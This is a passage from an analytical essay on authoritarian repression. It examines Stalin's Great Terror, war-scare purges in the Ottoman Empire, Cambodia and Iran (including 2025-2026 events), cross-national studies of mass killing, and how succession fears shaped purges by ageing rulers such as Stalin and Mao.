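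Regional officials made the terror larger by asking for higher quotas. But Moscow had refused such requests in 1930 and encouraged them in 1937, which suggests that the decision was Stalin's.

The elections may still have affected the timing. Stalin planned to complete Order 00447 just before the vote, and in 1939 he said the repression had helped the elections go smoothly. But the party had banned rival candidates in October 1937, and fear of the elections can't explain the further 48,000 executions that the Politburo authorised at the end of January 1938, well after the vote.

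### Ideology and character

Communist ideology helps explain who died. The party had spoken of destroying the kulaks "as a class" since 1929, and its police had kept lists of former landowners, priests and political opponents for years. A person's background could therefore count as evidence against him. Khlevniuk thinks Stalin extended the idea of destroying a whole class first to former oppositionists and then to every suspicious group. But the ideology was much the same in 1934 and 1935, when the government eased repression while seeking an alliance with Western democracies.

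Other writers start with Stalin himself, and some have called him paranoid or a psychopath. *Scorched Earth* (Baberowski, 2012) opens with the novelist Martin Amis's remark that "Stalin did it because Stalin liked it". That would make the terror at least partly gratuitous cruelty, and Stalin's note about beating a prisoner suggests he took some pleasure in it. At a dinner in November 1937 he toasted the destruction of all enemies of the state and their families.

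Stalin's character probably helps explain the scale, because few people would give so little weight to the death of a harmless person. It explains less well why the killing rose so sharply in the summer of 1937 and stopped by decree sixteen months later. Stalin had also treated Tukhachevsky quite differently when the police accused him of plotting against the state in 1930. Stalin wrote that the matter needed careful thought, waited several weeks, had Tukhachevsky confront his accusers, and pronounced him "100% clean". In 1937 Stalin had him shot within three weeks of his arrest. By then war looked much closer and the police had far more confessions to show Stalin, but seven more years in power may also have changed him.

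## Do war scares lead to mass repression elsewhere?

Stalin's terror is only one case, and both his ideology and his hold on the state were unusual. If the expectation of war pushes rulers towards preventive repression, rulers with different beliefs should react similarly. Governments in the Ottoman Empire, Cambodia and Iran attacked people at home whom they accused of helping a foreign enemy.

| Case | Real threat | People accused | Evidence the rulers had | What the state did |
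|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ottoman Empire, 1915 | Russian army in the east, Allied attack near the capital | Armenians | Some volunteers in Russian service, an armed stand at Van | Deported most Armenians, at least 600,000 of whom died |
| Cambodia, 1978 | War with Vietnam | People of the Eastern Zone | Lost battles, confessions under torture | Killed 100,000 people or more |
| Iran, 1988 | Invasion by armed exiles from Iraq | Political prisoners | The prisoners' opinions | Executed several thousand |
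| Iran, 2025 | Israeli air war, with agents inside Iran | Minorities, critics, Afghans | Some real leaks, many forced confessions | Arrested about 21,000, executed at least 19 as spies |

### The Ottoman Empire

The Ottoman Empire entered the First World War in late 1914 and was soon in serious danger. Russia destroyed much of an Ottoman army at Sarikamish that winter, and in early 1915 British and French ships attacked the straits that lead to Constantinople. The Committee of Union and Progress, a nationalist party that had seized power in a coup two years earlier, feared that Armenians would help Russia break up the empire.

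Some Armenians did help Russia. A few thousand, mostly Russian subjects, fought in volunteer units beside the Russian army. In April 1915 Armenians in the city of Van took up arms and held out until Russian troops arrived, but the governor's forces had already been killing Armenians in the area. Many thousands of Armenians were also serving in the Ottoman army.

On 24 April, the day before Allied troops landed at Gallipoli, police in Constantinople began arresting Armenian politicians, writers and priests. The government then deported Armenians towards the Syrian desert, even from towns hundreds of kilometres from the Russian front. Gendarmes and irregular fighters usually killed the men first. Massacre, hunger and disease killed many of the women and children on the way. Most estimates of the death toll are between 600,000 and 1.5 million. Most historians call this a genocide, a term the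 Turkish government rejects.

Historians disagree about how far fear explains the Armenian genocide. Ronald Suny, in *"They Can Live in the Desert but Nowhere Else"* (2015), argues that Ottoman leaders sincerely saw Armenians as a deadly threat, but that years of defeat and resentment had distorted their judgement. Taner Akçam, in *The Young Turks' Crime Against Humanity* (2012), puts more weight on a plan to change the empire's population. He cites orders limiting Armenians to 5 to 10% of the people in any district.

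The events of 1916 favour Akçam's account. By then, many of the deportees who had survived the marches were in camps around Deir ez-Zor, in the Syrian desert, starving, unarmed and far from the Russian army. That summer the authorities ordered the massacre of tens of thousands of them. Fear of a fifth column may explain why the deportations began when they did, but these people could no longer have helped an invader.

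### Cambodia's Eastern Zone

The Khmer Rouge, the communist movement that took over Cambodia in 1975, began large-scale raids on Vietnamese villages in 1977. Vietnam launched a large counterattack that December, much of it through Cambodia's Eastern Zone, and withdrew in January. Pol Pot, the Khmer Rouge leader, blamed the zone's officials for the defeat and accused them of working for Vietnam.

His evidence came largely from Tuol Sleng, a prison in Phnom Penh where interrogators tortured thousands of people, many of them Khmer Rouge officials, until they confessed to spying and named others. In May 1978 he sent troops from other zones into the east. The zone's leader, So Phim, killed himself in early June. The troops killed local officials and soldiers and then whole villages, on the theory that the people there had "Khmer bodies with Vietnamese minds". They marched many others west and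 gave them blue scarves that marked them for later killing. In *The Pol Pot Regime* (1996), the historian Ben Kiernan estimates that at least 100,000 people from the zone died, and perhaps 250,000.

The accusation then came true. Eastern officers who escaped the purge fled to Vietnam, which invaded at the end of 1978 and made one of them, Heng Samrin, head of a new government. Pol Pot lost power within eight months of attacking the zone.

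Pol Pot also had rivals to remove, so the earlier discussion of mass killing as a weapon against insiders applies here. But neither motive explains most of what his regime did. Between 1.5 and 2 million people died under the Khmer Rouge, many of them from hunger and overwork before the war with Vietnam became serious.

### Iran's prisoners in 1988

In July 1988 Iran accepted a ceasefire in its eight-year war with Iraq. Days later, several thousand fighters of the Mujahedin-e Khalq (MEK), an Iranian opposition group based in Iraq, invaded western Iran. Iranian forces defeated them within a week.

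Ayatollah Khomeini, Iran's supreme leader, ordered the execution of imprisoned MEK members who remained loyal to the group. Small panels of officials questioned the prisoners, often for a few minutes, and sent those who gave the wrong answers to be hanged. Most estimates of the death toll range from about 2,800 to 5,000, while the MEK claims 30,000.

The invasion was real, but these prisoners could have done little to help it. Many had been in custody since the early 1980s, and some had already served their sentences. Officials may have worried about what the prisoners would do once peace made it harder to keep holding them. That worry can't explain a second wave of executions, in which panels asked left-wing prisoners with no link to the MEK whether they prayed and believed in God. The historian Ervand Abrahamian, in *Tortured Confessions* (1999), suggests that Khomeini wanted to bind his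 followers together through shared bloodshed and expose the half-hearted among them. Hossein Ali Montazeri, Khomeini's chosen successor, objected and lost his place as successor.

### Iran's spy scare in 2025

Israel bombed Iran for twelve days in June 2025, and this time there were real spies. Israeli officials said their agents had smuggled drones into Iran and launched them from inside the country. Xinhua's *Iran executes man convicted of spying for Israel* (2026) relays an Iranian judicial report that one man had given Israel details of missile sites that Israel later struck. His confession is hard to trust, given how Iranian interrogators obtain confessions.

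Iran arrested far more people than could plausibly have been spies. The UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026) cites a police statement that officers had arrested 21,000 "suspects" by 12 August. When police detained people for online posts, they mainly targeted those who had criticised the war or called for it to end. State-affiliated media reported more than 700 arrests for "collaboration with Israel" in two provinces with large Kurdish and Arab populations. Officials called the Baha'i religious minority "spies of Israel", and Iranian agents interrogated at least 35 Jews about contact with relatives in Israel. The war also added to deportations of Afghans, who were under suspicion too. According to a figure published on ReliefWeb, 256,000 Afghans returned from Iran in June alone.

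Iran executed at least 19 men for espionage between June and December 2025, according to the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran. Three were Kurds whom the authorities had detained in 2022 and 2023, well before the war, and tried by video link in a few minutes. Iran Human Rights' *Gholamreza Khani Shekarab Hanged for Alleged Espionage* gives a lower total of at least 13 executions for spying for Israel in all of 2025, only two of them before the war.

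The wider surge in executions is weaker evidence for the war-scare theory. The UN mission reports 1,639 executions in 2025, up 68% from 2024, but nearly half were for drug offences and only 3% were for vague security charges such as "enmity against God". The increase also began before the war. Iran Human Rights' *At Least 98 Executions in June and 612 in First 6 Months* (2025) shows that executions more than doubled in the first half of the year, most of which fell before the war started.

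According to *Iran: Authorities unleash wave of oppression after hostilities with Israel*, officials and state-affiliated media called for faster executions, and some advocated repeating the prison massacres of 1988. The state did not repeat the massacres. Even if all 19 men had been among the 21,000 suspects, Iran would have executed about one in 1,100 of them, whereas Stalin's panels sentenced to death half of the people they judged under Order 00447.

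### The killing of protesters in January 2026

Iran's deadliest recent repression was a response to open opposition, so it is not evidence that war scares cause preventive repression. Protests over the economy began in late December 2025, spread to every province and turned into a revolt against the regime. Security forces killed most of the victims on and around 8 and 9 January, when millions of people were in the streets.

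Iran's government put the dead at 3,117, including members of the security forces. Iran Human Rights' *At Least 3,428 Protesters Killed in Iran; Serious Risk of Protester Executions* gave a documented minimum and noted a CBS News report of about 20,000. HRANA, a US-based rights group, later counted at least 7,007. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) say in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that the toll may have exceeded 30,000. Prothom Alo's *Rights group says confirmed Iran protest toll over 6,000* cites a claim of more than 36,500 from the exile television channel Iran International. The highest figures rely on unnamed sources, while the lower ones count documented deaths, and an internet shutdown made documenting them very difficult.

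Foreign enemies mattered more in the repression that followed. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran executed at least 59 men on political or security charges between 18 March and the end of August, according to cases compiled by Human Rights Watch (2026) and the Boroumand Center. Of these men, 29 had been arrested over the recent protests. Courts convicted at least eight protesters without evidence of spying, under an espionage law passed after the 2025 war. Officials called the protesters the "ground troops" of a US-Israeli coup.

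Recorded executions fell after the new war began, but the war changed who was executed. HRANA recorded 65 executions of all kinds between 18 March and 18 May 2026, compared with 198 in the same weeks of 2025. Iran Human Rights' *Mohammad Abbasi Fourteenth January 2026 Protester Executed* reports that those executed after 18 March included 26 political prisoners, six alleged spies and 25 people convicted of drug offences or murder. Political executions also continued after the death of the man who had led Iran since 1989. This fits the view that a ruler's position matters, although many of the same judges and security officials remained.

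### Whom do rulers call a fifth column?

Iran's accusations show that a ruler can use talk of foreign agents against people he has other reasons to dislike. The essay *The Disturbing Return of the Fifth Column* (Mylonas and Radnitz, 2022) argues that such claims spread when rivalry between states makes foreign meddling more likely and when nationalism makes the claims easy to believe. Leaders then use real fears and old prejudices to weaken opponents and unite their supporters.

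Which people a government targets depends on the conflict it faces. As Europe's empires collapsed, governments mostly suspected ethnic minorities. During the Cold War they suspected people for their ideology, and afterward for their ethnicity again. Croatian politicians in the 1990s treated the Serbs of the Krajina region as supporters of Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milošević, although most of them did not share his views at the time. In most of these cases officials couldn't observe loyalty, so they judged people by a visible label, as Stalin's police did in choosing many of their victims.

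A foreign link doesn't always lead to persecution. In *The Politics of Nation-Building* (2012), Mylonas compared how Balkan states treated about 90 minority groups after the First World War. He argues that a group with a friendly foreign patron could expect some accommodation, while a group with a hostile patron was in most danger where the government wanted to win back lost territory. A government content with its borders was more likely to press such a group to assimilate.

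Mylonas and Radnitz also warn that suspicion can be self-fulfilling, because persecuted groups may seek protection abroad, as the survivors of Cambodia's Eastern Zone did.

### What happens across many countries?

The Ottoman, Cambodian and Iranian cases are well known because many people died or were arrested, so these cases can't show how often threatened rulers hold back. Barbara Harff's *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (2003) avoids this problem by including crises that didn't lead to mass killing. She studied 126 episodes of internal war or regime collapse that began between 1955 and 1997 to find out what set apart the 35 in which governments or their rivals carried out genocide or politicide (the mass killing of a political group).

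Greater political upheaval raised the risk. So did several features of the country and its rulers:

- Autocracies had about three and a half times the odds of democracies.
- Countries with an earlier genocide or politicide had more than three times the odds of countries without one.
- An exclusionary ideology, meaning a belief that justifies persecuting some category of people, multiplied the odds by about two and a half. So did rule by an ethnic minority, and so did low trade with the outside world.

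If a democracy in upheaval had a 10% chance of mass killing, an otherwise similar autocracy would have about a 28% chance. If the autocracy also had an exclusionary ideology, the chance would be close to 50%.

Harff's model classified 74% of the episodes correctly. Predicting no mass killing every time would have been correct for 72%, but would have missed all 35 episodes that did involve mass killing. Her measure of upheaval also covers civil wars and collapsing regimes, not threats from abroad, so it is a better test of whether danger in general leads to killing than of whether a war scare does.

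In *Draining the Sea* (2004), Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Dylan Balch-Lindsay examined 147 wars between 1945 and 2000, defining mass killing as at least 50,000 intentional civilian deaths within five years. Mass killing was significantly more likely in guerrilla wars than in others. Among guerrilla wars, it was much more likely when the rebels seriously threatened the regime or had strong support from local civilians. This is some of the best evidence that danger itself makes governments kill. But the civilians in these wars were often feeding and hiding real fighters, unlike the former peasants Stalin had shot in case they became traitors.

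Gary Uzonyi's *Interstate Rivalry, Genocide, and Politicide* (2018) addresses the question more directly, and finds that governments with a long-standing foreign rival are more likely to begin genocide or politicide. Some of the causation could run the other way, since a government that massacres a minority may make an enemy of a neighboring state. Estimates of this kind are also imprecise, because there are only a few dozen cases of mass killing to study.

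### Threatened governments that did not kill

A ruler who fears a fifth column can usually lock suspects up instead of killing them, and a wrongful detention is easier to undo than a wrongful killing. Suppose each suspect has a 2% chance of being an enemy. Sparing an enemy would lose the ruler 100 units, and detaining anyone, guilty or not, loses him 1. Sparing a suspect then has an expected loss of 2, so he prefers detention. If killing a harmless person would lose him 10 units, through scandal, lost votes or his own conscience, killing a suspect has an expected loss of 9.8, and he still prefers detention. If it would lose him only half a unit, killing has an expected loss of about 0.5, the smallest of the three. The threat is the same in both cases, so his choice between detention and killing depends on how much an innocent death matters to him.

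Democratic institutions can make mass repression harder for a government to sustain, even if they don't make officials better at judging who is dangerous. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941, the United States interned more than 100,000 Japanese Americans, although, as Mylonas and Radnitz note, intelligence reports had found no credible evidence of large-scale espionage or sabotage. The Supreme Court upheld the removal of Japanese Americans from the west coast in 1944, but on the same day it ruled that the government could not keep detaining a citizen whose loyalty the government accepted. Britain interned about 27,000 Germans, Austrians and Italians in 1940, many of them Jewish refugees from the Nazis. After criticism in Parliament and the press, it released most of them by the following summer.

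Democracies have been far less careful with foreigners. British and American bombers killed hundreds of thousands of German and Japanese civilians in the same war. South Korea's elected government also killed its own citizens. After North Korea invaded in June 1950, President Syngman Rhee's police and soldiers shot tens of thousands of suspected leftists within weeks, and perhaps more than 100,000, to stop them from helping the invaders. The country had held its first elections only two years earlier, and its courts and parliament had little control over the security forces. Such control seems to matter, since Michael Colaresi and Sabine Carey's *To Kill or to Protect* (2008) found that large security forces made genocide more likely where the leader faced few constraints and less likely where he faced strong ones.

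Some autocrats also stopped at detention or expulsion. When exiles trained by the CIA landed at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961, Fidel Castro's police rounded up tens of thousands of suspected opponents and held them in theatres and stadiums. Cuba did have an underground working with the CIA. Castro executed some opponents but released most of the detainees after defeating the invasion in three days, though he might have treated them differently in a longer war. After invading Ukraine in 2022, Vladimir Putin denounced a "fifth column" of Russians who he said were mentally in the West. His government has fined, imprisoned and in some cases tortured opponents of the war, but has not killed them in large numbers.

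The best comparison with the Ottoman Empire is Tsarist Russia, its neighbor and wartime enemy. Russia's army also lost badly in 1914 and 1915 and blamed minorities. It expelled hundreds of thousands of Jews and ethnic Germans from areas near the front as possible spies, and soldiers robbed and killed many Jews during the expulsions. Yet the government, an autocracy with a long record of antisemitism, did not try to destroy either group.

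One difference is that the Tsar wanted to preserve an old order, while the Ottoman leaders wanted to remake their country around one nation. The Bolsheviks, the Khmer Rouge and Khomeini's followers also took power to transform society. Nam Kyu Kim's *Revolutionary Leaders and Mass Killing* (2018) found that leaders who took power through revolution were more likely than others to begin mass killing. Such leaders may simply face more enemies, and Castro was a revolutionary too. But a frightened ruler whose ideology already treats a class, faith or nation as the enemy has a group to suspect and a reason not to mind if most of its members are innocent.

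## Why do ageing rulers become more suspicious?

In October 1945 Stalin, who was 66, left Moscow for his first long holiday in nine years. Foreign newspapers speculated that he was seriously ill and named his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, as a likely successor. Stalin blamed Molotov for relaxing the censorship of foreign correspondents, and told other colleagues that he could no longer regard Molotov as his first deputy. Molotov apologised and kept his posts for the time being. Yoram Gorlizki and Oleg Khlevniuk describe the episode in *Cold Peace* (2004), a history of Stalin's last years.

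### The crown-prince problem

An ageing ruler is in danger whether or not he names an heir. In 1952 the political scientist John Herz called the danger of naming one the crown-prince problem. An heir takes power when the ruler goes, and his status attracts followers who could help him remove the ruler early. The heir has reason to hurry, because the ruler may choose someone else. But if the ruler names nobody, his supporters can't tell who will reward them after he dies. They prepare for a struggle, and some may decide to seize power before anyone else does.

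The economist Gordon Tullock argued in *Autocracy* (1987) that a ruler can reduce the problem by choosing an heir much younger than himself, such as his eldest son. Suppose a king of 60 can expect to live another 15 years. His brother of 55 would inherit at 70, if he lived that long, so he has a strong reason to seize the throne early. A son of 30 would inherit at 45, so he has less reason to do so.

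In *Delivering Stability*, Kokkonen and Sundell (2014) tested this argument on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They counted a monarch as overthrown if people in his own country forced him out or murdered him, or if he died in a civil war.

| Rule of succession | Monarchs | Overthrown | Average reign | Average age gap to successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eldest son inherits | 451 | 16% | 21.6 years | 22 years |
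| Elite elects a king | 386 | 49% | 12.4 years | 15 years |
| Next brother inherits | 124 | 57% | 9.1 years | 10 years |

Kings whose heir was a brother did worse than kings with no fixed heir, so a rival close to the ruler's age may be more dangerous than uncertainty about the succession.

The eldest-son rule may have been easier to adopt in kingdoms that were already stable. To allow for this, Kokkonen and Sundell compared different periods in the same state and adjusted for parliaments, religion and foreign threats. The risk of overthrow was still about two-thirds lower when the eldest son inherited than under election, and about two and a half times as high when the next brother did. Kings succeeded by a brother were also about four times as likely to have been overthrown as kings succeeded by a son. That comparison is weaker evidence, because people who overthrow a king can often choose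 his successor.

Few modern dictators can rely on a son to succeed them. In a talk at the New Economic School in Moscow, the political scientist Anne Meng reported that hereditary succession was very rare in dictatorships between 1946 and 2015, and that having a ruling party did not strongly predict a peaceful handover. In *Hereditary Succession in Modern Autocracies* (2007), Jason Brownlee studied 258 rulers who were not monarchs and found that the elite accepted a ruler's son mainly where no party had chosen a leader before.

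Written succession rules may have a similar effect. Frantz and Stein (2017), in *Countering Coups*, found that dictators with such rules faced fewer coup attempts, and argue that the rules give ambitious insiders a reason to wait. Meng (2021), in *Winning the Game of Thrones*, found that African autocracies were more likely to hand over power peacefully if the constitution named the vice-president as successor. She argues that a vice-president controls enough resources to deter other factions from disputing his claim.

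However, rulers may name heirs because they are already safe, in which case the heir may not be what protects them. Sharman (2023), in *Coup Risk and Designated Successors in Autocracies*, estimated the risk of a coup in 103 countries and found that autocracies were less likely to have a vice-president when that risk was high.

Naming an heir also disappoints everyone else who wanted the job. In November 2017 Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe, aged 93, dismissed his vice-president, Emmerson Mnangagwa, and seemed to be preparing to hand power to his wife. The army stepped in, Mugabe resigned within three weeks of the dismissal, and Mnangagwa replaced him. Mexican presidents, who could serve only one term, avoided this problem by letting several ministers appear to be in contention for as long as possible. According to Sharman, Mexico had 11 peaceful handovers under this system between 1934 and 2000.

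### When supporters expect the ruler to die

These studies show that succession endangers rulers, but not that rulers respond with purges. *Political Succession* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2017) links succession risk to purges by including shocks to a ruler's health in selectorate theory. Supporters stay loyal partly because they expect future rewards, which the ruler can't provide if he dies.

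Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2018), in *Political Loyalty and Leader Health*, set out the arithmetic. Let *h* be the chance that an established ruler lives to the next period. A loyal supporter's chance of a lasting place in the winning coalition is then

*h + (1 − h) × W/S.*

A supporter keeps his place while the ruler lives, but after the ruler's death he has no better chance of a lasting place under the next ruler than any other member of the selectorate.

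The ruler in the earlier example has 100 units a year to spend and needs 10 supporters from a selectorate of 1,000. When he is healthy, he must pay each supporter about 1 unit a year to stay loyal. The table shows what he must pay this year as his health fails, if whoever rules afterwards goes back to paying 1 unit per supporter.

| Chance that the ruler survives the year | Loyal supporter's chance of a lasting place | Defector's chance | Payment needed this year |
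|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 90.1% | 1% | 1.9 |
| 50% | 50.5% | 1% | 5.5 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 1% | 9.1 |

A ruler with an even chance of surviving the year therefore has to give his ten supporters 55 of his 100 units, up from 10. His best option is to hide the illness. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith point out that the Shah of Iran in 1979 and Ferdinand Marcos in 1986 were both chronically ill when their supporters let mass protests bring them down.

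Researchers tested the theory by finding out how leaders had died. Of 1,048 leaders who died within ten years of leaving office, 446 had a chronic disease, such as cancer, that people close to them would probably have noticed. These leaders were much more likely to lose power by force when they were near death, especially if they depended on a small coalition.

A purge can help a failing ruler by removing potential plotters and leaving fewer people to pay. But in their 2022 article, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith expect a ruler whose supporters think he is dying to widen his coalition rather than purge it, because his successor will bear the consequences.

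A ruler of 80 also has fewer years in office to lose than a ruler of 50, so if he cared only about holding office, he would have less reason to repress anyone. Suspicion in old age makes more sense in a ruler who fears prison or execution, or who cares what will happen to his work and reputation after he dies.

There is little cross-national evidence that rulers purge more as they age. Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita found in *Political Life Cycles* that freedoms and public goods decline the longer a leader stays in power. But that finding concerns time in office rather than age, and a loss of freedoms need not involve a purge. The argument that rulers purge more late in their reigns therefore rests mostly on individual cases.

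### To kill a rival or spare him

A ruler's fear of losing power depends partly on how he has treated the people he defeated. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin model this in *The Killing Game* (2015). The winner of a struggle for power can execute the loser and rule unchallenged for a while, or spare him and face him again. But if the winner executes the loser and is later defeated himself, the next winner may be too afraid of him to spare him.

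Suppose, purely for illustration, that ruling is worth 10 to the winner of a power struggle, living out of power is worth 6 and death is worth 0. If he executes the loser, he has a 20% chance of losing power to someone else. If he spares him, the chance is 40%. In a country where rivals spare a defeated ruler only if he has spared others, execution is worth 0.8 × 10, or 8, and mercy is worth (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 6), or 8.4, so he shows mercy.

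If every past ruler has killed his defeated rivals, the current ruler expects to be killed whenever he loses, whether or not he spares his rivals now. Mercy is then worth only 6 to him, so he kills. The same man would behave differently in the two countries because their earlier rulers treated rivals differently. Egorov and Sonin give Venezuela between 1830 and 1970 as one example, where deposed rulers usually went into exile.

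Egorov and Sonin also find that the motive to kill is stronger where power passes within a dynasty. Members of a royal family have a claim by birth that they can't convincingly give up. In the Ottoman Empire, this made killing part of the succession. Sharman notes that for about two centuries no rule decided which prince would succeed. The sultan sent his sons to govern provinces, they raced to the capital when he died, and the one who won over the court and the army had his brothers killed. A law code attributed to Mehmed II, who conquered Constantinople in 1453, allowed a new sultan to do this for the sake of order.

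In 1595 Mehmed III had 19 brothers strangled, some of them small children. Murad III had his five brothers killed in 1574, though his physician reported that the sultan wept and hesitated for hours first. But sparing a brother or letting him escape was risky. After Cem lost the 1481 struggle for the throne to his brother Bayezid II, he escaped abroad, and for more than a decade Christian rulers could threaten to send him back at the head of an army.

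Brothers died mostly at the start of a reign, but the same system gave an ageing sultan reason to fear his sons, who had their own provinces and troops. Selim I forced his father, Bayezid II, from the throne in 1512. In 1553 Selim's son Suleiman, then 58, had his eldest surviving son, Mustafa, strangled. Mustafa was 38 and popular with the army, and some soldiers were reportedly saying that Suleiman was too old to lead them.

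From 1617 the throne usually passed to the oldest male in the dynasty, and sultans more often confined their brothers to the palace than killed them. Soldiers and officials deposed five of the eight sultans who came to the throne between 1617 and 1695. Kokkonen and Sundell's results would lead us to expect this, since plotters now usually had another adult prince they could put on the throne. But the palace troops had also grown more powerful, so the change in succession may not be the main reason.

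### Stalin's last years

By 1940 Stalin had killed almost all his former rivals, so he had little reason to expect mercy if he fell. His Politburo colleague Anastas Mikoyan later recalled that in 1948 Stalin said he was getting old and named two possible heirs. Aleksei Kuznetsov, a Central Committee secretary, might lead the party, and Nikolai Voznesensky, the head of state planning, might lead the government.

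Early in 1949 Stalin dismissed both men. The Leningrad Affair began with a trade fair that officials in Leningrad, Kuznetsov's former base, had held without proper permission, and it grew into a charge of plotting against the central leadership. Both men were shot on 1 October 1950. About two dozen people were executed in all, and the police imprisoned or exiled many of the victims' relatives.

Stalin moved more slowly against his oldest colleagues. In January 1949 the police arrested Molotov's wife, Polina Zhemchuzhina. In March Stalin took the foreign ministry from Molotov and the foreign trade ministry from Mikoyan, but left both men in the Politburo. In October 1952 he attacked them before the Central Committee and kept them out of the party's new inner bureau.

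In January 1953 the Soviet press accused a group of doctors, most of them Jewish, of murdering Soviet leaders for foreign intelligence services. The prisoners in this "Doctors' Plot" included Stalin's own physician, Vladimir Vinogradov, who had reportedly advised him to retire. Stalin had a stroke on 1 March. His guards were afraid to disturb him and waited hours before entering his room, and his colleagues did not bring in doctors until the next morning. He died on 5 March, and a month later his successors announced that the case was false.

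Stalin's choice of targets fits the crown-prince problem, because he turned on the men whom he or others had named as heirs. But the two he killed were in their mid-forties, while Molotov was almost 59, and by Tullock's reasoning the younger men could most easily wait to succeed Stalin. They may have been more vulnerable because Georgy Malenkov and Lavrentii Beria, who competed with them for Stalin's favour, had good reason to feed his suspicions.

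A model by Mingxing Liu and co-authors may help explain the timing. They argue that dictators have to tolerate threatening lieutenants who are good at handling dangers to the regime, which gives those lieutenants time to build their own followings. Stalin had needed Voznesensky to help run the war economy, but by 1949 he no longer did.

Gorlizki and Khlevniuk think Stalin acted more from calculation than madness in these years. He frightened his colleagues and played them off against one another, bringing Nikita Khrushchev to Moscow in late 1949 as a counterweight to Malenkov and Beria, but he kept most of the group in place. Even if he was more suspicious in old age, he killed far fewer people than before. Official figures record fewer than 4,000 death sentences for political crimes from 1950 to 1952, compared with more than 680,000 in 1937 and 1938.

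### Mao and his heirs

In 1961 Mao Zedong told a British visitor that Liu Shaoqi, China's head of state, would succeed him. A few months later Liu told a large party conference about peasants who blamed the recent famine 30% on nature and 70% on human error. The famine had followed Mao's Great Leap Forward and killed tens of millions of people.

In 1966, at 72, Mao launched the Cultural Revolution and encouraged students and workers to attack party officials. Liu lost his posts, Red Guards beat him, and he died in detention in 1969. Estimates of the death toll range from several hundred thousand to about two million, and most of the victims had nothing to do with the succession.

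Mao may have feared what Liu would do after Mao died. In *Mao's Last Revolution* (2006), Roderick MacFarquhar and Michael Schoenhals stress how strongly Mao reacted to events in the Soviet Union, where Khrushchev had denounced Stalin three years after Stalin's death. A ruler with this fear has reason to remove even an heir who is willing to wait for power.

The historian Joseph Torigian doubts that Mao and Liu were fighting over rival policies. He says in Democracy Paradox's *Deng Xiaoping is Not Who You Think He is* (2023) that the difficulty for Liu and others was managing a suspicious leader who kept changing his mind and whose thoughts were hard to guess. On that view, Liu could have offended Mao without meaning to challenge him.

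Mao's next heir was his defence minister, Lin Biao, named in the party constitution of 1969. When Lin's allies pressed in 1970 to keep the post of head of state, Mao took this as a bid for power and began to criticise them. In September 1971 Lin fled with his wife and son, and their plane crashed in Mongolia, killing everyone on board. The government said Lin had plotted to kill Mao. Lin's son, an air force officer, does seem to have discussed it, but Frederick Teiwes and Warren Sun argue in *The Tragedy of Lin Biao* (1996) that Lin himself was a reluctant heir with little interest in power. If they are right, Mao's suspicion helped create the plot.

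A ruler may fear an heir who is strong enough to succeed him. In 1976 Mao settled on Hua Guofeng, who had little following of his own and so posed little threat to him. That also made Hua a weak successor, and within about two years of Mao's death Deng Xiaoping had become China's most powerful leader. Meng likewise found that naming a successor without a power base doesn't secure the succession.

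### Illness, isolation and selection

Old rulers might also become suspicious because their minds are failing. Alexander Myasnikov, one of the doctors at Stalin's deathbed, thought that hardened arteries in the brain had affected Stalin's judgement. That may explain some of his behaviour in 1952, but he had far more people killed when he was 58. Doctors diagnosed Mao's motor neurone disease in 1974, after Liu and Lin had both died.

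Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested a broader version of this idea. If sick leaders lose power because they govern badly, economic growth should fall as they approach death. They found that it rose significantly, which suggests that sick leaders spend more to keep their supporters. Growth is only a rough measure of a leader's abilities, though, and a poor guide to whom he trusts.

A second possibility is isolation. A ruler who has punished honest advisers for decades has few people left to tell him his fears are groundless. In another model, Egorov and Sonin show how this isolation can reinforce itself. Repression makes a ruler less likely to fall but makes losing power more dangerous for him, so he puts more weight on loyalty and less on competence. Better-informed subordinates then have less chance of stopping his mistakes. This depends on years of repression, not on age, so it should also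 affect a man of 50 who took power at 25. It is hard to separate from ageing because every ruler grows older in office.

Suspicious rulers may also last longer in office. Suppose half of all new rulers are suspicious and half are trusting. If a suspicious ruler has a 5% chance of losing power each year and a trusting one has a 10% chance, about 36% of the suspicious rulers will still be in office after 20 years, compared with 12% of the trusting ones. Three-quarters of the survivors will be suspicious, even if no ruler has become more suspicious. This selection could explain why old rulers as a group are more suspicious than new ones, but not why Mao turned on two heirs he had chosen himself.

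### Long reigns that ended quietly

Some ageing autocrats never purge their likely successors. Francisco Franco, who ruled Spain for 36 years, was 76 when he named Prince Juan Carlos as his heir in 1969. The prince was 31 and had no army or party of his own, so he was close to the heir Tullock would have recommended. Franco's regime remained brutal towards its enemies, executing five militants two months before he died in 1975.

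Félix Houphouët-Boigny led Ivory Coast from independence in 1960 until he died in 1993. He jailed many colleagues over invented plots in 1963 and 1964, early in his rule, but did nothing similar as he neared death. The constitution named the head of parliament as successor, and that man took over after a brief dispute.

Fidel Castro handed power to his brother Raúl in 2006, when illness forced him to stop work. Raúl was only five years younger and had run the armed forces for decades. On the European evidence, that made him the most dangerous kind of heir, yet he had waited 47 years without seizing power.

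A ruler can also try to influence what follows him without destroying his heirs. *In the Shadows of Great Men*, by Jiang, Xi and Xie, argues that ageing leaders' efforts to manage the succession temporarily constrain their successors. Deng Xiaoping removed two party leaders he had promoted, Hu Yaobang in 1987 and Zhao Ziyang in 1989, but didn't have either of them killed. He gave up his last party post later in 1989 but kept great influence. Deng had seen what happened to Mao's heirs, and Mao had purged him twice.

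## Do rulers who feel safe treat their subjects better?

If autocrats repress mainly to survive, Félix Houphouët-Boigny's milder later years should be typical. We would then expect rulers to leave most people alone unless they feel threatened.

### Rulers who want office and rulers who want power

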